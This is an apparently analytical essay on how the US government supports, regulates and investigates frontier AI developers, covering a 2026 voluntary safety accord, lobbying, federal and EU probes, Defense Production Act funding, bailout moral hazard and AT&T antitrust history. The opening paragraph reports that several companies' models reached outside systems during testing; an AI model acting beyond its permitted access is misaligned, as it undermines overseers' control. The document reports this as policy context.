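On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They had reason to promise something. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

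1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

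The White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know exactly what to check.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. A company that broke its promise could still face legal consequences, because the FTC can treat false public statements as deceptive. But the FTC would have to show that the company misled people, which is harder than showing that it missed a deadline.

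Opponents in Congress blocked a bill for mandatory reviews of AI models on the same day. The accord's supporters can argue that companies will adopt voluntary checks faster than Congress can write rules, and that standards for a new technology need frequent revision. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's text allows for later laws. A voluntary promise can delay those laws by making them look unnecessary, or prepare for them by getting companies used to audits. Illinois will soon require audits by law, so the largest developers will have to pay for them either way.

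### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal filings. Those totals cover lobbying on all issues, including taxes and trade. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national regulation, said it raised $125 million for election spending that year. Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $25 million with his wife. The couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump.

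Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. The donation came about two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, so officials who resented the company had a political reason as well as a contractual one.

Large donations show how much a company cares about a policy, but not whether it got the policy it wanted. After this spending, the industry still had no federal preemption statute, and three states had frontier safety laws.

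### Investigations of cooperative and uncooperative companies

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that regulators are not protecting the developers that the military needs. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI received a subpoena even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic had refused. The investigation began in the summer, around the time the commission was proposing to displace state AI laws. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

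A good relationship with the Pentagon gives AI developers even less protection from European regulators. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the testing incidents both companies had disclosed. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, nearly ten times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

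Some developers have also asked for stricter rules. Anthropic endorsed California's safety law in 2025 and opposed the ten-year moratorium. A simple account of regulatory capture doesn't easily explain these positions. Stigler's point about barriers against new competitors could, but it doesn't fit the frontier laws well, since they mostly apply to the largest developers.

### Did military cooperation buy regulatory relief?

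AI companies can cooperate with the military and be deregulated without a trade between them and the government. An official who believes the country is in a race with China will probably want both more AI in the military and fewer rules for AI companies, even if no company asks for a trade. Evidence of a trade would have to be something this belief doesn't explain. The best evidence would be a document in which an official promised regulatory relief in return for military access, or made relief depend on it, but no such document is public.

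Without one, the most informative cases are those where officials can choose which company to help or hurt:

| Event | Does it fit an exchange? | Other explanation or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department joined xAI's suit in April 2026 | Yes, because xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms | Trump had criticized the Colorado law in December 2025, and the suit could help every developer |
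| The Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June | Yes, because Anthropic had refused the terms | Officials may have had real security concerns, and they later lifted the restrictions |
| The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | No, because only one had refused | The outcomes could still differ |
| Anthropic and Meta signed the Accord | No, because neither is on the Pentagon's list of classified-network suppliers | Officials may have wanted every large company included |

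The timing is also evidence against a trade of military access for preemption of state AI laws. Republicans were already pushing to block state laws in the spring of 2025, before the Pentagon's July awards. Trump signed his order a month before Hegseth demanded any-lawful-use clauses, and about five months before the classified-network agreements, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to May. An informal understanding could have existed earlier, but preemption would have been a poor reward because it would help Anthropic too.

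A better test would compare how officials treated each company before and after it answered the Pentagon. Suppose agencies opened two inquiries a year into every developer before the companies answered, then one a year into each company that accepted the terms and three into the one that refused. Favoritism could explain that gap of two inquiries. But Anthropic is the only company that has publicly refused, and it also funded opponents of the administration's AI policy and had several security incidents. With a single case, counting inquiries can't separate these causes. Internal emails might, as Michael's memorandum did in the supply-chain case, and the FTC's decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic will be more informative if the commission explains why it treated similar conduct differently.

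## Public money and the prospect of rescue

Preemption and legal defenses cost the government little money, but frontier developers also need enormous amounts of capital. Officials who consider AI a strategic industry can help supply that capital in several ways, some of which put far more public money at risk than others.

| Form of support | What the government gives | What it gets | Who loses if things go badly |
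|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land and faster permits | Sites and staff time | Rent, and data centers on American soil | Mainly the developer and its lenders |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Credit | Interest or a fee, and new capacity | Taxpayers, up to the unpaid amount |
| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy at a set price | A secure supply | Taxpayers, if the market price falls |
| Research partnership | Computers and expert staff | A model it can run itself | Each side loses what it put in |
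| Equity stake | Cash, or nothing if the company donates shares | Part ownership | All shareholders, including the government |
| Rescue | Whatever keeps the service running | Continued supply, perhaps shares | Depends on the terms, but usually taxpayers |

### Land, power and laboratories

Electricity is one of the main limits on new data centers. In an October letter to the White House, Lehane (2025) of OpenAI wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He asked for faster environmental reviews of data centers on federal land and suggested that officials could justify the faster reviews on national security grounds.

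In July 2025 Trump told agencies to open suitable federal land to data centers, and the Energy Department picked four of its own sites. This costs the Treasury little, because companies pay for construction. But if a utility builds new power lines for a data center that never opens, it may recover the cost from its other customers. CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to infrastructure approvals, which would give the public a benefit beyond the rent on the land.

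Research partnerships cost even less. Los Alamos ran OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer, which gave the laboratory a frontier model for classified work and OpenAI a demanding customer. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) called the arrangement a rare exception and asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips and data centers under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

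One weakness of the comparison is that oil stored underground keeps for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so the government would have to keep buying new ones. OpenAI would benefit because agencies would have somewhere to run its models. But government-owned chips can also run competitors' models, which would make the government less vulnerable to hold-up by any one developer.

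### Title III of the Defense Production Act

The government can compel deliveries under Title I of the Defense Production Act, and under Title III it can help companies expand production through purchases, purchase commitments, grants, loans and loan guarantees. For Title III support, the president generally has to determine that the item is essential to national defense and that industry won't supply enough of it in time without help.

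A 2025 deal with MP Materials, an American rare-earth mining company, shows how a purchase commitment works. The Pentagon promised a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for the company's main magnet material for ten years. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon owes the $50 difference. It also agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred stock. A similar promise to a data center company would be riskier, because the price of a given amount of computing usually falls quickly, so the government could spend years paying above the market rate.

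Title III money has so far not gone to AI developers. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in July 2025. The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million of it for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. The article names no AI developers among the recipients, though extra power could help data centers indirectly.

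Officials announced several of these projects alongside Republican candidates in close races, weeks before the midterm elections. That fits Grabow's complaint that presidents use the Act to subsidize favored industries. The administration answers that bases and weapons factories need reliable power. This is true, but the same standard would cover nearly any large energy project, and it would easily cover AI as well.

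The fund is also small by AI standards. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, calculated in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's commitments averaged about $175 billion a year. At that rate, $1 billion would cover about two days of commitments.

### Intel and the proposals for stakes in AI developers

The nearest precedent for a government stake in a frontier developer is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion for roughly 10 percent of the company. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, most of them under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to get without giving up any,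 though it got the money sooner and with fewer conditions.

The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But it got the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages a sale the government would dislike. Taxpayers now gain or lose with Intel's share price. Intel warned investors that having the government as a major shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76 percent of its revenue.

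Altman first suggested a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to share the gains from AI with citizens. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, cites reports that OpenAI might donate shares to start the fund. In June Trump said such a stake would be "almost" a partnership with the American public. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

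*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) points out that nobody had identified a clear legal mechanism for the government to take a stake. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, and even 1 percent would be worth nearly as much as the government paid for its Intel shares. Officials had unpaid grants to convert into Intel shares, but they have nothing comparable for OpenAI. By mid-June the White House still hadn't said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one, according to Fortune (2026).

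A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). His office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion. Sanders also wants the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm the public. Roll Call reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

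According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if they lost value. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would shrink, along with the dividends that households had come to expect, and millions of voters would then have a reason to want the companies rescued. A donated stake of 1 percent creates the same problem on a smaller scale, and a developer might see it as a cheap way to give the government an interest in its share price.

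### The "backstop" episode

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in a public interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for data center chips. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." She said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", as quoted in AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

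Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want" government guarantees for its data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI". A day later, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration.

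Altman said that aid for a domestic supply chain was "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI, PYMNTS reported. Lehane's letter, sent nine days before Friar spoke, partly supports him. Lehane requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and cables, and named Title III as one source of money. In her first letter on the subject, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren went beyond what Lehane had written, saying that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act money that could prop up its own data center investments.

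But Lehane also asked to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, which would help OpenAI directly. He put the company's planned data center investment at over $400 billion in three years. If all of it qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion to whoever owned the buildings and equipment, though some of it probably wouldn't qualify. Still, OpenAI could disclaim a guarantee and seek a much larger benefit than anything Title III now offers. The public also pays for a tax credit at the start, whether or not the data center ever makes money.

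### How large a rescue could be

In a January 2026 letter, Warren wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualized revenue was $20 billion. She calculated a shortfall of up to $300 billion. Leaving out revenue before 2028 and assuming no growth after 2030 raises her estimate, but she also lowers it by assuming that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on these commitments. In February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. OpenAI's revenue has also roughly doubled since Warren's letter.

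A rescue wouldn't have to cover the full $1.4 trillion, because much of it is for computing that suppliers haven't delivered, and a failing company can renegotiate or abandon such contracts, especially in bankruptcy. Existing debt is a better measure of the immediate danger. Warren wrote that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. Companies like Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud provider, would therefore be among the first to suffer if OpenAI stopped paying. Politicians might face demands to rescue those partners' lenders before anyone asked them to rescue OpenAI.

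### Moral hazard in numbers

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A government can create it without spending anything, because lenders respond to the expectation of a rescue.

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year to build a data center. The project has a 10 percent chance of failing, in which case it is worth nothing. Lenders could earn 4 percent on safe government bonds, so they require an interest rate r that gives them the same return on average:

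(1 + r) × (chance of repayment) = 1.04

With no prospect of a rescue, the chance of repayment is 0.90 and r is about 15.6 percent. Suppose lenders think the government is 80 percent likely to repay them if the project fails. The chance of repayment rises to 0.98, and r falls to about 6.1 percent. The developer saves roughly $940 million in interest, even though no official has promised anything.

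The lower rate also makes bad projects attractive to the developer. If this data center would earn 10 percent when it succeeds, the developer wouldn't build it at 15.6 percent interest but would at 6.1 percent, with an expected profit of about $350 million. Taxpayers face an expected cost of about $850 million. The expectation of a rescue has therefore led the developer to borrow for a project that, as a whole, does $500 million worse on average than government bonds would.

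An explicit guarantee can be less harmful than an unspoken one, because the government can charge for it. In the example, a fee of $850 million would remove the subsidy, and the developer would drop the project. This is a reasonable argument for Friar's original idea, provided officials could estimate the risk and were willing to charge the full fee.

Public denials may do little to change what lenders expect. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, issued securities stating that the government didn't guarantee them. Investors lent to the companies at low interest rates anyway, and in September 2008 the government took both over. Sacks's promise was probably sincere, but it doesn't bind a later president who has to decide on a rescue during a war.

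### Banks in 2008, suppliers in wartime

Governments rescue banks mainly because bank failures spread. Banks borrow from each other and from depositors who can withdraw their money at any time, so trouble at one bank leads people to pull money from others. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, officials had about a day to decide on AIG, an insurer that owed money to banks around the world. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion and the government took 79.9 percent of the company. AIG's shareholders lost most of their investment, but its main creditors got their money back. Lenders learned from this that lending to a large enough borrower is safe, and that expectation produces the 6.1 percent rate in the example.

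The wartime argument for rescue depends less on contagion. If soldiers use a model to plan operations, suddenly losing it could lead to deaths even if no other company failed. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when it guaranteed up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed, the largest defense contractor. The measure passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government made money on the fees.

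Much of Lockheed's trouble, however, came from a civilian airliner whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had just gone bankrupt. Lockheed's military importance helped protect it from the consequences of a commercial gamble. An AI developer could end up in the same position, since it would owe most of its debts for data centers that serve businesses and consumers, while Pentagon contracts bring in a tiny share of its revenue. Britain handled Rolls-Royce differently, buying the aircraft-engine business and keeping it running without taking on the old company's debts.

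### Is a model easier to replace than a bank?

Altman and Sacks both argued in November 2025 that other developers would keep operating if one failed. Sacks counted at least five American companies with frontier models. Customers can switch between models more easily than a financial system can absorb a collapsed bank, and one developer's failure might help its rivals by sending them customers and staff.

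The removal of Claude is the best available test. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace the model, and said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work by then. This partly supports Altman and Sacks, because the military replaced a model it had relied on heavily, during a war, without rescuing or buying the supplier. But officials dealing with a failing bank may have only a weekend to act. If an AI supplier failed that quickly, a military that needs six or seven months to switch models would want someone to keep the old one running in the meantime.

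Keeping only the military service running would cost the government far less than rescuing the whole company. A bankruptcy court can let a company continue operating while it sorts out its debts, and the government could lend enough to maintain that service. Shareholders and existing lenders would still take their losses. How urgently the government had to act would depend on how the service was set up. Claude Gov, which runs without Anthropic's involvement, could keep working for a while after a bankruptcy, while OpenAI's cloud-only service might stop sooner.

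The Claude case was also unusually favorable because Anthropic was solvent, it offered to help with the transition, and its rivals had money and computers to spare. A fall in demand for AI could hurt several developers and their cloud providers at once. The Pentagon's other suppliers might then cut capacity just when it needed them, and officials would find it much harder to let any one of them fail.

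## Protection from competitors and antitrust law

A developer with few competitors can charge more and is less likely to need a rescue. A government can limit competition on purpose, by keeping foreign products out or dropping an antitrust case. It can also do so by accident, when it sets security rules that are hard for new companies to meet. The best evidence on how long such protection lasts comes from AT&T, the telephone company, which had the Pentagon's support in two antitrust cases. AT&T stayed intact after the first case but was broken up as a result of the second.

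### The head start from classified work

A company needs a facility clearance to work on classified contracts, and an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for one. The sponsor needs a reason to share classified information with the company, usually a contract, which is hard to win without a clearance. The company also needs cleared staff and, for the most sensitive work, rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. Officials examine its owners as well, so foreign investors can cause delays.

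These checks have a good purpose, which is to keep spies out of companies that handle military secrets. But they cost a small company far more, relative to its size, than a large one. A start-up that spends $2 million a month during the 18 months that Anthropic's vetting took would spend $36 million before its first classified sale. At its July 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in about five hours.

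A developer can avoid part of the delay by selling through a cleared partner, as Anthropic did at first. The partner then decides which models to offer, so some of the advantage passes to companies like Palantir. A new company can also overcome the barrier. Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024, was on the Pentagon's list of classified-network suppliers by May 2026, though it wasn't a typical small company and had Nvidia among its investors.

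Early integration gives a supplier a second advantage, because changing models means repeating tests and rebuilding software. CNAS points out that customers may be locked into an application while its maker switches easily between models. Something similar happened with Maven, where the Pentagon replaced Claude within months but soldiers kept using Palantir's software. Early military work therefore seems to have entrenched the integrator more than the model developer.

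### An antitrust defense for rivals that cooperate

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, and it can make even useful cooperation risky. In an emergency, a government may want competitors to share information or pool equipment. Section 4558 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, part of the Defense Production Act, gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they do this under an approved "voluntary agreement". Approval normally takes several steps:

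1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's permission to approach them.
2. The official issues rules on how companies may write and carry out agreements. The attorney general must approve these too.
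3. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings announced at least seven days ahead. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and the chair sends them a full transcript. The public may attend unless the official closes the meeting for a reason such as secrecy.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding.
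5. The companies carry out the agreement with a federal employee at their meetings. It expires after five years unless officials renew it, and they can end it sooner.

After an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure, the president can skip the early consultation in step 1, but he has to make that decision personally.

The protection covers civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. A company that uses this defense must prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct was within the agreement and that officials actively supervised the work. The company loses the defense if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. In an emergency, the company also has a defense against customers who sue for breach of contract, if carrying out the agreement was the main cause of the breach.

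For example, four developers might have an approved agreement to warn each other about attempts to steal model weights and to lend each other data centers in a crisis. The defense would cover sharing a warning, but not agreeing on a minimum price for Pentagon contracts at the same meeting, and the transcript would give prosecutors evidence. The defense also wouldn't help a developer that bought a rival or acted alone in using its market power to shut one out, unless an approved agreement somehow covered that conduct. European regulators wouldn't have to recognize the defense.

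The government used this section on April 23, 2026, when it approved revised plans for a group of American nuclear fuel companies, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*. The companies may coordinate on everything from uranium mining to reprocessing to end the country's reliance on foreign enriched uranium. The FTC gives another use as an example, in which companies make ships available to the military in an emergency.

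AI developers may have good reasons to want similar protection. CNAS thinks cooperation on safety could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but warns that competition officials might mistake it for collusion. In May 2026 it asked the government to specify when developers may coordinate. Section 4558 offers one way to do that, with better safeguards than a private understanding. However, the officials who must approve and supervise an agreement all work in the executive branch, apart from the FTC, which mostly advises and monitors, so the attorney general might not resist much if a president wanted to favor a group of companies.

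### AT&T under federal control

In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T promised to stop buying competing telephone companies and to let independent ones use its long-distance lines, in order to avoid an antitrust suit. On July 31, 1918, during World War I, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the country's telephone and telegraph lines, including AT&T's. He put them under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the government to own them.

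AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, feared he couldn't raise money for new lines. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the head of Western Union reassured him, "It's your salvation." That was close to the truth. The Post Office didn't know how to run a telephone system, so Burleson left AT&T's managers in charge. In October he signed a contract that kept the company's dividend at $8 a share, covered its taxes and made the government responsible for any losses. He also let telephone companies charge for installation, which AT&T had wanted for years.

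Burleson thought competing telephone systems were wasteful. He ordered companies to continue with merger plans and appointed Nathan Kingsbury, who had promised to stop such purchases, to a two-person committee that would negotiate the mergers. Burleson approved 34 consolidations, a small number in an industry with thousands of companies, so the change in policy probably mattered more than the mergers. Janson and Yoo conclude that Burleson, rather than Vail, was a significant force behind the return of monopoly.

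Not all of Burleson's policies favored AT&T. He said he would order long-distance companies to connect local ones that asked, where practical. But policy generally moved toward a single system, and it continued to do so after the war. The government returned the lines on August 1, 1919, after rates had risen and the public had turned against federal control, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That One Year*. In 1921, Congress exempted telephone company mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them.

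### Cases postponed during the Second World War

During World War II, the government openly delayed antitrust enforcement. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had brought a record number of cases, and military officials complained that executives were preparing for trial instead of producing weapons. In March 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt approved a procedure that let the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy ask to postpone a case if it would interfere with war production. If the attorney general disagreed, the case was still postponed unless he could persuade Roosevelt to let it proceed.

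Congress suspended the time limit for antitrust prosecutions that year so that a long war wouldn't let companies escape prosecution. Prosecutors had accused General Electric, for example, of conspiring with Krupp, the German arms maker, to control the price of tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in cutting tools. The trial was postponed until after the war, and in 1948 a judge convicted the company but imposed only small fines.

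This seems a reasonable way to handle a real conflict between a trial and a war, because someone has to request a delay in writing and the case survives. But a company still benefits from delay, because it keeps the profits in the meantime, witnesses forget, and a new administration may care less about the case.

### How the Pentagon helped AT&T in 1956

In January 1949, President Harry Truman's Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its telephone equipment, and to split Western Electric into three companies. The same year, Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In his reply, AT&T's president pointed out that one part of the government was asking for help from an organization that another part wanted to break up.

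When Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, his antitrust chief wanted to clear a backlog of 144 cases. That July, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that breaking up AT&T would damage defense work. A congressional investigation later found that AT&T had helped draft the letter. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* describes Pentagon staff lobbying to have the case against AT&T dismissed. AT&T was building missiles by then and would soon have a major role in SAGE, a computerized air-defense system.

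AT&T settled on January 24, 1956, and kept Western Electric. In return, it agreed to limit its business to regulated communications and government work, and to license its patents to anyone. The Pentagon probably contributed to this result but wasn't the only cause. In 1953, Justice Department officials had hinted that they would give up on separating the companies if AT&T offered something that let the department save face.

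The settlement was lenient in leaving AT&T whole, but the government got something for the public in exchange. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that the settlement opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies. Economists found that innovation building on those patents rose by 15 percent outside telecommunications, with small and medium-sized companies doing much of the new work. AT&T had already licensed some inventions fairly freely, including the transistor, so the settlement doesn't deserve all the credit for the semiconductor industry.

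AT&T's customers benefited less. The company had long forbidden them to attach other firms' devices to its telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that made calls more private. Federal regulators sided with AT&T until an appeals court overruled them. According to Corrigan, the company had also held back some of its own inventions, such as an answering machine, because it feared they would hurt its main business. However, a California investigation had found that Western Electric's prices were 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers.

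### Why the same argument failed in 1981

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* explains that both suits rested on the idea that AT&T's combination of equipment and telephone service was inherently bad for competition. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case. He argued that the military depended on AT&T's network to control its strategic forces, and that a single company could restore service after an attack faster than several could.

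This was a serious argument during the Cold War, but several things had changed since 1956. Rivals such as MCI were already selling long-distance service, so competition no longer seemed technically impossible. The trial judge, Harold Greene, had heard months of evidence. The attorney general had stepped aside because he had been a director of one of AT&T's subsidiaries. That left the decision to William Baxter, the antitrust chief, who said he would "litigate it to the eyeballs". President Ronald Reagan didn't order him to stop, and in September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case.

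AT&T agreed on January 8, 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and did so two years later. The settlement released AT&T from the 1956 limits on its business, a change it badly wanted so that it could sell computers. The settlement also addressed part of the Pentagon's concern by requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The government could get the coordination it needed without keeping the telephone network under one owner.

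The Pentagon's support helped AT&T keep its structure for almost 28 years after the first settlement. That support worked when prosecutors were already looking for a compromise, but failed once AT&T had competitors and the official in charge was willing to go to trial. Even then, it might have succeeded if Reagan had intervened. An AI developer that expects military work to protect it from antitrust law is relying on similar political luck.

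Google has made a version of AT&T's argument. In March 2025, after losing a case over its monopoly in internet search, it told the Justice Department that proposals to break it up would harm national security. The department dropped a demand that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but still wanted it to sell the Chrome browser. In September a judge refused to order that sale. He reasoned mainly that Google hadn't used Chrome to break the law and that AI products were creating new competition for search, so national security doesn't seem to have decided the outcome.

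### How concentrated the AI industry is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share. A market split equally among ten companies has an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. The 2023 federal merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Data from CNAS allow rough HHI estimates for chips and cloud computing, and the Pentagon's announcements allow a similar calculation for its suppliers.

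| Market or group | Known shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, end of 2025 | Nvidia has about two-thirds | At least 4,400 |
| Cloud computing | Google, Amazon and Microsoft together have about two-thirds | At least 1,500 |
| Pentagon AI awards, July 2025 | Four, with equal maximums | 2,500 |
| Classified-network suppliers, May 2026 | Eight; amounts unknown | 1,250 if equal |
| OpenAI, Google and xAI alone | Three of those eight; amounts unknown | 3,300 if equal |

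The last three rows are only a guide, because a contract's maximum isn't what the government spends. An accurate figure for frontier models is hard to calculate because companies like Google bundle models with other products. CNAS regards OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders, with several others close behind. Open-weight models have about 30 percent of the wider market for AI models and cost about 90 percent less to use.

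Counting companies also overstates how independent they are. Nvidia is one of the Pentagon's eight classified-network suppliers and has invested in three of the others, OpenAI, xAI and Reflection. Microsoft, also one of the eight, owns part of OpenAI. These stakes don't give Nvidia or Microsoft control, but they may make each less willing to compete hard against companies it partly owns. CNAS adds that trouble at one central company could spread quickly to the others.

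The cost of computing power and the shortage of experienced researchers explain much more of this concentration than military contracts do. Military contracts contribute very little to it and are a tiny part of developers' revenue. Government policy could matter more if it removed the cheapest competitors.

### The appeals about Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that cheaper Chinese models threatened the market and national security. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser to Trump in 2019 and 2020, replied in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026). He accepted that China was a real rival but accused the companies of turning patriotic language into "a protection racket". He also argued that strict state rules, which Anthropic supports, are easier for large companies to afford than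 for new ones.

Grogan's article is openly partisan, and much of it attacks Anthropic's support for nonprofit organizations. It doesn't identify a specific trade restriction that either company requested. But there is a real conflict of interest. If an open-weight model costs a tenth as much as a closed one, a business that spends $100,000 a year on it might have to pay $1 million after a ban, and some of that money would go to American developers.

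The companies can answer that a warning may be true even if they profit from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, in violation of the terms of service. This practice, called distillation, lets a competitor copy some of the results of expensive research at low cost. On April 23, 2026, the White House announced an effort to counter it. CNAS also notes that users can remove the safety filters from open-weight models, and that Chinese models tend to have weaker safety standards.

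The security case is strongest for narrow measures, such as stopping distillation or keeping Chinese models out of military systems. A ban on every Chinese model would be harder to justify, because it would also stop a small business from running one on its own computers for harmless work. A ban on all open-weight models would hurt the American companies that publish them and would look much more like protection for the leading developers.

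### National champions or competition?

The case for protecting leading companies goes beyond Chinese imports. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal reject the argument that the United States should depend on its leading companies to stay ahead of China, and that restraining them through regulation or antitrust enforcement would therefore help China win. Such companies are often called national champions.

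This argument has some merit. Frontier models need enormous investment, and a company that expects competitors to copy its work may invest less. AT&T's monopoly profits paid for Bell Labs, which did pioneering work on semiconductors and solar cells. A single developer might also find it easier to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. CNAS gives Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as an example of tight control reducing risk. It also cites reports that safety measures use 5 to 16 percent of the computing needed to run leading models, which developers may be tempted to cut when competition is fierce.

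Corrigan argues the opposite. Large companies tend to improve existing products, while smaller companies are more likely to try something that would make those products obsolete. If every American developer follows the same approach, the industry becomes what he calls a "digital monoculture", with shared weaknesses and a greater chance of being surprised. He suggests that a competitor like DeepSeek might have appeared in the United States if the industry had been more varied. This suggestion is speculative, but the general concern is reasonable for a military that has to plan for surprises.

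Corrigan also accepts that too much competition can reduce innovation. Research suggests that innovation rises with competition at first, then falls when profits become too small to pay for research. Nobody knows exactly where frontier AI fits in this pattern. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept releasing better models while competing closely, so there is little sign yet that they need protection from competition to keep investing.

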